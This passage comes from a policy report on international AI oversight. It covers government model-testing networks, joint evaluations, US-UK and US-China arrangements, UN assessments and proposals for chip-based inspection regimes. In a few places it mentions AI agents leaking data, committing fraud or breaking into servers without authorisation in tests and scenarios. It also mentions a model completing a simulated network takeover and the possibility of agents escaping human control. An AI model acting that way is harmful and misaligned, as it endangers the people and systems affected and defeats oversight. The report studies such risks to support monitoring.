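Legislators could also let developers use the OECD's form for part of a legal filing. A developer would answer the common questions once, and each government would add its own questions about catastrophic risk. This would save companies some work and give governments answers they could compare. Regulators would still need the power to check the answers, since the OECD's form would not make them more reliable.

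### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Even with accurate reports, a government won't know how likely a disaster is. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post by outside authors that does not represent official OECD policy, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Officials can assess a risk when they can reasonably estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. They face uncertainty when they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, they may know that a model can help with hacking but not how many more attacks will follow.

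The post recommends a guide by three researchers, developed with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila. The guide advises governments to put less effort into predicting probabilities and more into resilience, by reducing weaknesses, stopping harm from spreading, and keeping the ability to change course as they learn more. Waiting for certainty has drawbacks, because organisations are already adopting the technology. The share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to OECD figures cited in the post.

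This advice affects what governments should look for in monitoring data. If a test shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network, a health ministry can check whether its hospitals have such networks and start repairing them without knowing the probability of an attack next year. An incident report can likewise show which safeguard failed, even if nobody knows how often that happens.

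But resilience costs money, and a government can't repair every weakness at once. To choose between protecting hospitals and protecting the electricity grid, officials still have to judge which attack is more likely and which would do more harm. Rough estimates may be enough if officials revise them as test results and incident reports arrive.

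## How governments share test results and warnings with each other

Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, and people use them in nearly every country. Most governments therefore get test results and incident reports from abroad, if they get them at all. A government can learn from other countries' testing institutes, make an agreement with a better-informed government, or deal directly with a developer. For now, it will learn much more from these sources about how to test a model than about what the newest models can do.

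### The network of testing institutes

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's appointment as coordinator in December 2025. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

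The network has no authority over developers. The UK coordinates it and leads the drafting of shared guidance, and members meet alongside large research conferences. Members want different things from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among CAISI's aims in taking part, while the British minister for AI spoke mainly of public trust. Members can agree on how to measure a model despite these differences, but they might find it harder to agree that a particular company's model is unsafe.

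### Testing the same model in several countries

Members published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. They mainly wanted to find out whether different institutes would get the same result.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | Singapore and UK |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Open-weight and closed models, names withheld |
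| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Agents that might leak data or commit fraud, hacking |
| Languages | 14 for the general questions | 10 for the harmful requests | 9 for leaks and fraud |

The results of the 2024 pilot varied more than its simple tasks would suggest. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) explains that all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem and asked it to reason step by step. The American team scored 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The teams then compared their code and transcripts and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final answer from the text. After the debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%,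 and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 points to 1.6.

A larger gap on the reading test came from differences in how the teams prompted the model, not from bugs. Some of the questions had no answer in the text, so a model could score badly by making one up. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked the model to reason before answering, and got a score of 82.7. The British team gave only basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples to basic instructions and got 77.5. If the three governments had agreed to issue a warning about any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have issued one.

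Testers can reasonably give a model either basic or careful instructions. Basic instructions may be closer to what a casual user would write, while careful ones bring out more of what the model can do. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually the better guide, because a determined attacker will also write careful instructions. But a government that receives another country's score needs to know how much effort the testers put into their instructions.

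In the February 2025 exercise, members produced 6,000 new prompts by translating questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into languages including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. A government whose citizens speak those languages can't safely rely on English-language results from Britain or the United States. The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on what counted as a safe answer, even with detailed guides. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) recommends trying several grading models, and varying the wording and language of their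 instructions, before relying on their grades.

The July 2025 exercise tested agents on about 1,500 tasks using about 1,200 simulated tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. In an earlier exercise that tested conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99%. Because the two exercises used different models and topics, the comparison is only weak evidence that safeguards built for conversation work less well when a model can act.

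Human reviewers disagreed with one grading model about 23% of the time and with the other about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the reviewers. A government that relied on one of these models alone to grade 1,000 tasks would get about 230 to 280 verdicts that its own reviewers would reject. This is important for small institutes, which have the most to gain from automated grading.

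The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, which the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes as the AI Office's main contribution. The testers found that doubling an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but warned that this might not hold for better models. Within a year, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so shared advice about testing can go out of date as fast as the tests themselves. The testers also found faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models had failed, so the test setup may have caused some of the failures.

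*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists nine of the network's ten members as participants. It does not list the United States, whose institute has agreements with most of the leading developers.

In February 2026, members published their points of agreement, including that testers should decide on the purpose of a test before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance document in time for its meeting in Seoul that summer. The guidance explains how to choose settings, score answers and get the best performance out of a model. The three institutes had made these choices differently in 2024.

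This work makes results comparable but doesn't provide new ones. No published joint test has covered a model that the network identified as an unreleased frontier model, so members need another way to learn what such a model can do before its release.

### The agreement between the UK and the US

The UK has had better access than any other foreign government. In April 2024 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the United States to develop tests together. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with its American counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the two institutes also planned to work together on their feedback to companies. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results. According to Transformer,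 the memorandum still covers research and model testing.

The memorandum isn't a treaty, and American companies didn't sign it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, summarising a Politico story, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had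 still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. He was at the United Nations that week proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The Trump administration reversed its position in October, a change that The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on the 11th. The next day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He had lobbied for this access, and credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence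 of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The American request was partly reasonable, but it delayed a skilled tester, and Americans also benefit when AISI finds a weakness before release. Both institutes could have received the model on the same day, with the UK promising to keep its findings private until the US had made its repairs. That would have addressed most of the concern.

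Other allies have lower priority. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the June 2026 executive order as part of a wider "securitisation" of frontier AI, in which governments treat decisions about who may use a model as security matters and make them outside open politics. An ally can't easily appeal against such a decision or even find out the reasons for it.

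### Agreements between companies and other governments

Governments can also deal directly with developers. Anthropic opened an office in Singapore in October 2026 and signed an agreement with the country's government on technical exchanges about model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The Straits Times notes that the agreement does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models. Organisations in Singapore can apply to a programme that lets them use Anthropic's latest released models to test their own security. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for vetted organisations and is working to extend it to some Singaporean government agencies.

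This can help a ministry find holes in its own network. It does much less for monitoring, because Singapore will learn of a new model's abilities when the public does. The exchanges on incident response could be more valuable if they lead each side to name a contact and agree on a deadline for calling. Australia, which learned of the breach of its Medicare portal through a public mailbox, is negotiating with OpenAI over the same questions.

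Developers benefit from working with AISI because it has skilled staff and a record of finding flaws. Most governments can't offer that. The network's smaller members could request access together and pool their testers, so a company would negotiate one agreement instead of eight or nine. But the company would have to trust more people with its secrets, and might insist that testing happen on computers it controls.

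### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

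The two governments' written accounts are close in substance but differ over the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to that wording, while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The leaders seemed further apart. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, but Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

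The public terms leave out the details the channel depends on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who is at each end of the channel.

The November exchange probably did not take place as a meeting of the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side and has dealt with Vice Premier He Lifeng, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that the channel's details had not been settled. By the start of December, neither government appeared to have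 announced a separate session on AI or said that the channel was working.

Trump and Xi did discuss AI, so the governments could count their meeting as the exchange. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would be a substantial commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. Nobody has said how either country would check compliance. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

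In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that for a channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to do so. China already requires network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents to a regulator within hours. In the United States, Jay Clayton's task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but no federal law requires them to.

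Experts disagree about the threshold for a call. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's server and copied files without damaging anything, the incident could warrant a call under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

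The lower threshold seems better for government systems and critical infrastructure. The channel's most important use would be to stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may respond before it knows how much harm the intruder has done. For ordinary websites, a higher threshold would keep the channel from filling up with trivial cases.

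A call would not prove that an attack was an accident, however, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also blame a runaway agent. To be believed, the caller might have to hand over logs of what the agent did, which could expose the model's abilities and the company's methods. The other government might also not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

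Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it has regular access to senior officials but is also exposed to disputes over other issues. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The channel would be more resilient if technical staff kept in touch regardless of what happened to tariffs.

### What stops governments from sharing

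Trade secrets limit what a government may pass on. An institute usually gets an unreleased model by promising the developer confidentiality, so AISI might need the developer's permission before telling Canada or Kenya about a weakness. The network avoided this problem by using open-weight models at first and later hiding the models' names. But a health ministry choosing an agent can't use the finding that "Model B" behaved safely in at most 35% of tasks if it doesn't know which model that is. Developers could agree in advance to let testers tell named institutes about overall scores and severe weaknesses, after giving the developer a few days to respond.

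Classified findings are harder to share. The US government uses secret hacking tests to decide which models its testing framework covers, and an ally without the right clearances may not be able to learn a model's score. Intelligence agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US have exchanged secrets for decades through the Five Eyes alliance. In June 2026 the alliance's cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning about AI-driven risks, ExecutiveGov reports. Only four of the network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so Japan, France or Kenya might receive the general warning without the evidence behind it. Testers could reduce the problem by writing an unclassified summary of each finding at the start, instead of waiting for a request.

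Some details are dangerous whether or not they are classified, such as a full account of how testers got a model to help with a chemical weapon. Network members listed what to share as an open question in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since proposed that testers explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive datasets and jailbreak techniques. That is sensible for a public report, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model may need the withheld details, which it would have to receive through a confidential channel.

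Rival governments have an extra reason not to share warnings, because a warning about a new AI ability shows the other side what is possible. The Trump administration regards the American lead as a defence against Chinese models that it calls dangerous. Governments can discuss accidents more easily than abilities, because they can report that an AI agent has escaped without revealing how good the model is. This may be why the September agreement created a channel for incidents, while Bessent still only expected an exchange of testing methods.

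A government willing to share test results or a warning may still not know whom to call. CAISI is the US government's main contact for companies that want to collaborate on testing, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, but that role concerns industry. A Kenyan official with an urgent finding about an American model might reasonably try CAISI, the National Cyber Director or Clayton's task force. Each member of the network could name one office to take such calls and hold practice calls a few times a year, which would also show whether the person who answers can reach someone with the power to act.

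### Lessons from computer emergency response teams

Computer security has had a system for sharing warnings since 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The US government then funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have a national team, and hundreds of teams belong to a global forum called FIRST.

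A warning about a software flaw typically goes through these steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it to the software's maker or to a response team.
2. The maker or the team confirms it, and the flaw gets a public identification number so that everyone can refer to the same thing.
3. The maker has a limited time, often between 45 and 90 days, to write a repair.
4. Teams warn one another in confidence if attackers are already using the flaw.
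5. The maker publishes the repair, and the teams tell everyone to install it.

Teams mark their messages with colours to show how far the recipient may pass them on. Red messages are only for the people in the exchange. The recipient may share amber messages with people in its own organisation and its clients if they need to know, green messages with the wider security community, and clear messages with anyone. AI institutes could easily adopt this system. If AISI found that a model could take over hospital networks, it might mark the transcripts red, the type of weakness amber, and the advice to install updates clear. Testers could then share part of what they found without publishing everything.

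Governments could use existing computer security teams for break-ins by agents, because an agent that enters a server without permission has caused an ordinary computer security incident. Australia, for example, has a 24-hour cyber security hotline that OpenAI could have called.

The comparison with software flaws is weaker for dangerous abilities. A software flaw is a mistake that the developer can correct, but a model's skill at hacking may be inseparable from its skill at programming. The developer of a closed model can add filters or withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model is public, a warning only gives other governments time to strengthen their defences.

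Response teams also depend on the many people who look for flaws in products they can buy. Almost nobody outside the developer can examine an unreleased model, so there may be no independent person to report a flaw. A team that receives a report of a software flaw can also usually reproduce it exactly, but when three capable institutes ran the same reading test on the same model, their scores differed by more than nine points. An AI warning would need to include the model's version, the settings and the instructions the testers used, or the government receiving it could not tell whether it had found the same problem.

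## The United Nations, shared scientific assessments and proposals for an international agency

People who call for an international body on AI may want it to do any of three jobs. It could assess the evidence, which requires scientists and time. It could give every state a place to discuss the evidence, which requires a meeting hall and a secretariat. Or it could verify that companies and governments keep their promises, which requires access to their data centres and some penalty for refusing it. By December 2026, international bodies were doing the first two jobs, but none was verifying how anyone developed frontier AI.

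### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the drafts, but the writers had the final say. They reviewed published research and company documents, noted where experts disagreed, and recommended no policies. They didn't test models themselves and had no power to demand data.

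The 2026 edition, published in February, was fairly firm about some current risks. It reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems weren't capable enough to escape human control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own. They couldn't say whether progress up to 2030 would slow, continue or speed up sharply, or whether AI would help attackers more than defenders.

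Such a review goes out of date quickly. Two months after the review came out, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. Bengio's team publishes shorter updates between editions, but these still depend on what companies and testers have made public.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body in August 2025. Resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel to supply evidence and a regular meeting of governments to discuss policy, as Fudan University explains. The Secretary-General proposed 40 experts after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

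Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, three months after its first meeting. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The test data that government experts receive is mainly what developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work. It listed their effectiveness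 as a gap in the evidence, so a government designing a monitoring programme can't yet look up which reporting duties reduce harm.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Over 100 experts under one chair | 40 members, supported by UN staff |
| Scope | General-purpose AI, especially emerging risks | Benefits and risks of AI, including jobs, languages and children |
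| Military AI | Not a main subject | Excluded by the resolution |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Access to companies' private data | Only if companies offer it | Only if companies offer it |

The two assessments share a chair and draw on much of the same research. The UN panel cites Bengio and colleagues for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the reliance on developers' goodwill. A minister who reads both therefore shouldn't treat the second as independent confirmation of the first.

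The panel covers subjects that a review of frontier risks can easily miss. For example, it describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that rendered "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". The panel also has a better claim to speak to all governments, because their representatives appointed it. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs see their work as a common baseline for all countries, including those that don't build AI.

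Ressa said the panel included findings only if they had broad scientific consensus. This makes the report harder to dismiss, but the panel may have to leave new or disputed evidence for a later edition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is even more cautious, because governments approve its summaries line by line. That process is slow, but a government that has approved a summary can't easily reject it later. Neither AI assessment needs government approval, so both can come out faster, but governments can also ignore them more easily.

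In 2024, Belfield expected some of the work on an IPCC-style report to move to the United Nations. Instead, the Safety Report and the UN panel now both do this work. They could divide the subject, with the Safety Report covering severe risks in depth and the panel publishing the short thematic briefs its mandate allows. For example, a brief comparing how countries record AI incidents would help governments that have no testers of their own.

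### What the UN meetings and the summits decided

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could attend, and Secretary-General António Guterres said it would "begin to turn science into shared action" (United Nations (2026)). The resolution calls for the Dialogue's co-chairs to summarise the discussion, so the meeting created no binding duties. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present its next report.

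Attending the Dialogue has some value for countries without frontier developers. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. At the Dialogue, they can ask why a developer warns some governments about an incident and not others, though they can't make the developer answer.

The UN Security Council has more power because it can bind every state, as it did in 2004 when it ordered governments to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned the Council about the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported, but a briefing doesn't decide anything. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council can't impose inspections on either of the countries where companies build most frontier models.

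Governments have also met at a series of AI summits outside the UN.

| Summit | Main result |
|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause serious harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and governments planned to define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and UK did not |
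| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that emphasised access and benefits |

The Seoul plan mattered most for monitoring. Governments intended to have proposals on the thresholds ready to consider before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The companies' promise was more durable because California later made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers.

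The UN panel describes the summits and similar venues as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". Each host chooses its own priorities, and no permanent staff follow up on what the previous host agreed. Belfield suggested a permanent secretariat to check between summits whether companies had kept their promises. It could also have asked governments what had happened to the thresholds.

### Belfield's four institutions

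The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. In 2023 several academics, companies and leaders, including Guterres, suggested an equivalent for AI. Belfield thought the idea had attracted criticism partly because nobody had worked it out in detail, and proposed four institutions that would support one another:

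1. **National regulation.** Each government monitors large training runs and data centres on its own territory.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It writes common safety standards, checks that members follow them, and shares the benefits of AI.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency hasn't found compliant. The model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards.
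4. **A partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States.** It would eventually carry out frontier training runs itself, at a few heavily secured sites.

The fourth proposal, a joint project between governments, goes far beyond monitoring. Belfield argues that it would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a technology company or a single state. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit. But the governments would own part of the project they were supposed to oversee, and might be reluctant to report its failures.

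Belfield expected the agency to grow slowly out of existing work. Testing institutes would evaluate models and cooperate with one another, the summits would produce common standards, and monitoring and inspections would follow. The institutes have done some of what Belfield expected, but the summits haven't produced the standards, so an agency would have little to inspect against.

The agency would inspect particular companies and data centres. In a 2023 proposal that Belfield discusses, Trager and colleagues suggest that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead. Its staff would examine whether a country's regulator had adequate laws and enforced them, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. This would be cheaper and expose fewer company secrets, but the international body would depend on the national regulator, which might want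 to protect a domestic company.

### How inspectors would check a declaration

Suppose a country declares that it has 480,000 advanced AI chips at five data centres and that nobody is using them for an unreported frontier training run. Belfield's methods could be combined with those in Barnett's *The Closing Window* as follows.

1. **Compare the declaration with sales records.** Belfield would give each chip an identity number and log every transfer, starting with reports from just six companies, including the designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. If the records show 500,000 chips delivered, 20,000 are missing. At 10^15 operations a second each, and busy 40 per cent of the time, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days.
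2. **Check where the chips are.** The agency sends a chip a puzzle and times the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, since light can't travel further in half that time.
3. **Check what they are doing.** Remote tests look for undeclared training. Inspectors also compare the companies' published safety documents with what national regulators and testing institutes have found.
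4. **Visit the sites.** Inspectors examine chips at random for signs of tampering. If someone has altered 1 per cent of them, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.
5. **Look for undeclared sites.** Satellite images, electricity use and supply records may reveal a hidden data centre. Random sampling at the five declared ones would not.

Not every step is feasible yet. Barnett and colleagues give a low readiness rating to methods for checking that new chips contain the promised monitoring features. A country might also keep its missing chips at a military base, and Barnett warns that states may refuse to admit inspectors there even if they have nothing to hide. If nobody trusted the remote methods, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Switching them off would also end every useful service running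 on them.

A simpler rule is easier to verify. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, and rival governments could check compliance by watching the few factories able to produce them. The researchers rate the technology for confirming a factory shutdown as ready. But a moratorium would deprive hospitals and universities, as well as frontier developers, of new chips. A rule aimed only at dangerous training would do much less damage, but inspectors would need to see inside data centres to enforce it.

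### What states would get for joining

Members would receive help with skills and computing, and some assurance that their rivals weren't cutting corners. The main inducement would be chips, because developers need each new generation to stay competitive, so a country couldn't buy one large stock and then leave. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all computer chips, so it would affect almost no ordinary buyers.

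This inducement is weakest for the two countries that matter most. The United States already has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN panel, and its companies design the leading chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands control essential steps in making those chips. In theory these allies could use that control to put pressure on the US government, but they rely on American military support.

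China has 15 per cent of that computing power and would have more to gain. It already faces American export controls, and Belfield notes that the agreement would offer a way to loosen them in return for inspections. But the United States would have to agree, and it tightened its chip controls in November 2026. For now, countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, would have the strongest reason to accept inspectors.

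Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than a universal one. But Barnett argues that states will accept long-term limits on AI only if they are confident their rivals are complying too, which would probably require an agreement between the United States and China. An allied agency couldn't tell the US government what was happening in Chinese data centres, though it could still spare companies from having to meet a dozen different standards.

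### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | Yes, for now |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled item | 1 to 3 companies at many steps | AI looks easier to control |
| Visible facilities | Enrichment plants and reactors | Data centres with very large power supplies | Mostly |
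| Amount needed | Fixed by physics | Falls every year | No |
| Traces of past activity | Radioactive particles | Few, if the operator deletes the records | No |
| Copying the result | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the file can copy the model | No |

The first three rows give Belfield's case for the comparison. He argued that training AI still takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity, in reply to critics who had called AI intangible software that inspectors could never find. He accepted that description only for the finished model. He estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

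A harder problem is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as engineers learn more. The IAEA can use a fixed figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting smaller sites. Barnett therefore thinks that a lasting limit on AI would also require restrictions on research into more efficient training, which nuclear inspectors don't have to enforce.

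Hidden AI work would also be harder to discover than hidden nuclear work. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was visiting its declared sites. The agency then gained wider access and began to take swabs, because uranium processing leaves particles that are hard to clean away. A chip keeps no comparable trace of its past use once its owner has erased the memory and the logs.

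Inspectors also can't count models the way they count nuclear warheads. Barnett notes that the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that developers create many copies during ordinary training. This makes deletion hard to prove, so verification works much better before a dangerous model exists than after.

The IAEA applies its full safeguards to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to open. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, it would inspect the United States and China least, although they have most of the computing power. It would instead have to apply the strictest checks to the strongest states, which the IAEA has never done.

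### The case against an agency

Critics say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but don't agree about the danger of AI. Belfield answers that testing will supply the missing evidence. After two years of tests, that seems only partly right. The tests have shown that models can carry out serious cyberattacks, but the UN panel still found the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic poorly understood, and the American government mostly acted on its own in response to the new models.

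Inspections could expose trade secrets. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason, and the treaty still has no inspectors. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors look only for tampering. This would protect companies reasonably well, but it would reveal little about how a developer tests its models or uses them internally. National regulators and auditors would still be responsible for examining those practices.

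Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The Soviet Union had objected to such inspections for decades, so earlier agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence. An AI agreement could start the same way, with promises that each side can check without on-site inspections.

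Negotiating an international AI agency would probably take too long to keep up with the technology. The IAEA had existed for over 13 years before its members settled on a model agreement for comprehensive inspections. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only in 2017. An AI agency that took as long to develop might end up with rules for a kind of AI no longer in use.

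A chip agreement could also entrench the lead of the countries that already have the chips. Many governments see the nuclear treaty as a bargain that lets a few states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to the rest. Belfield acknowledges this objection and proposes sharing computing power and expertise to address it. Members would have to write those benefits into the agreement from the start, since a country that had already submitted to inspections would have little leverage to demand them later.

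### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to, and judges how reversible each one is.

| Could governments reverse it? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | States refuse verification; companies gain political influence |
| With difficulty | 6 | Chips spread to untracked owners; chip factories open in many more countries |
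| Almost certainly not | 5 | Training becomes far more efficient; someone releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

A government that rejects inspectors today can still admit them in five years, but by then it may no longer know where the chips are. Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can say in advance how much spread would be too much. The paper's ratings are its own judgements, not measurements, and it comes from an institute that favours halting dangerous AI development. A reader who thinks such a halt unnecessary has less reason to preserve the option.

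Some of the recommended steps would also help ordinary monitoring. Governments could record who owns large numbers of AI chips and encourage small users to rent computing power from cloud companies instead of buying chips. Barnett also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are. Each could check most of the other's list by satellite, without on-site inspections.
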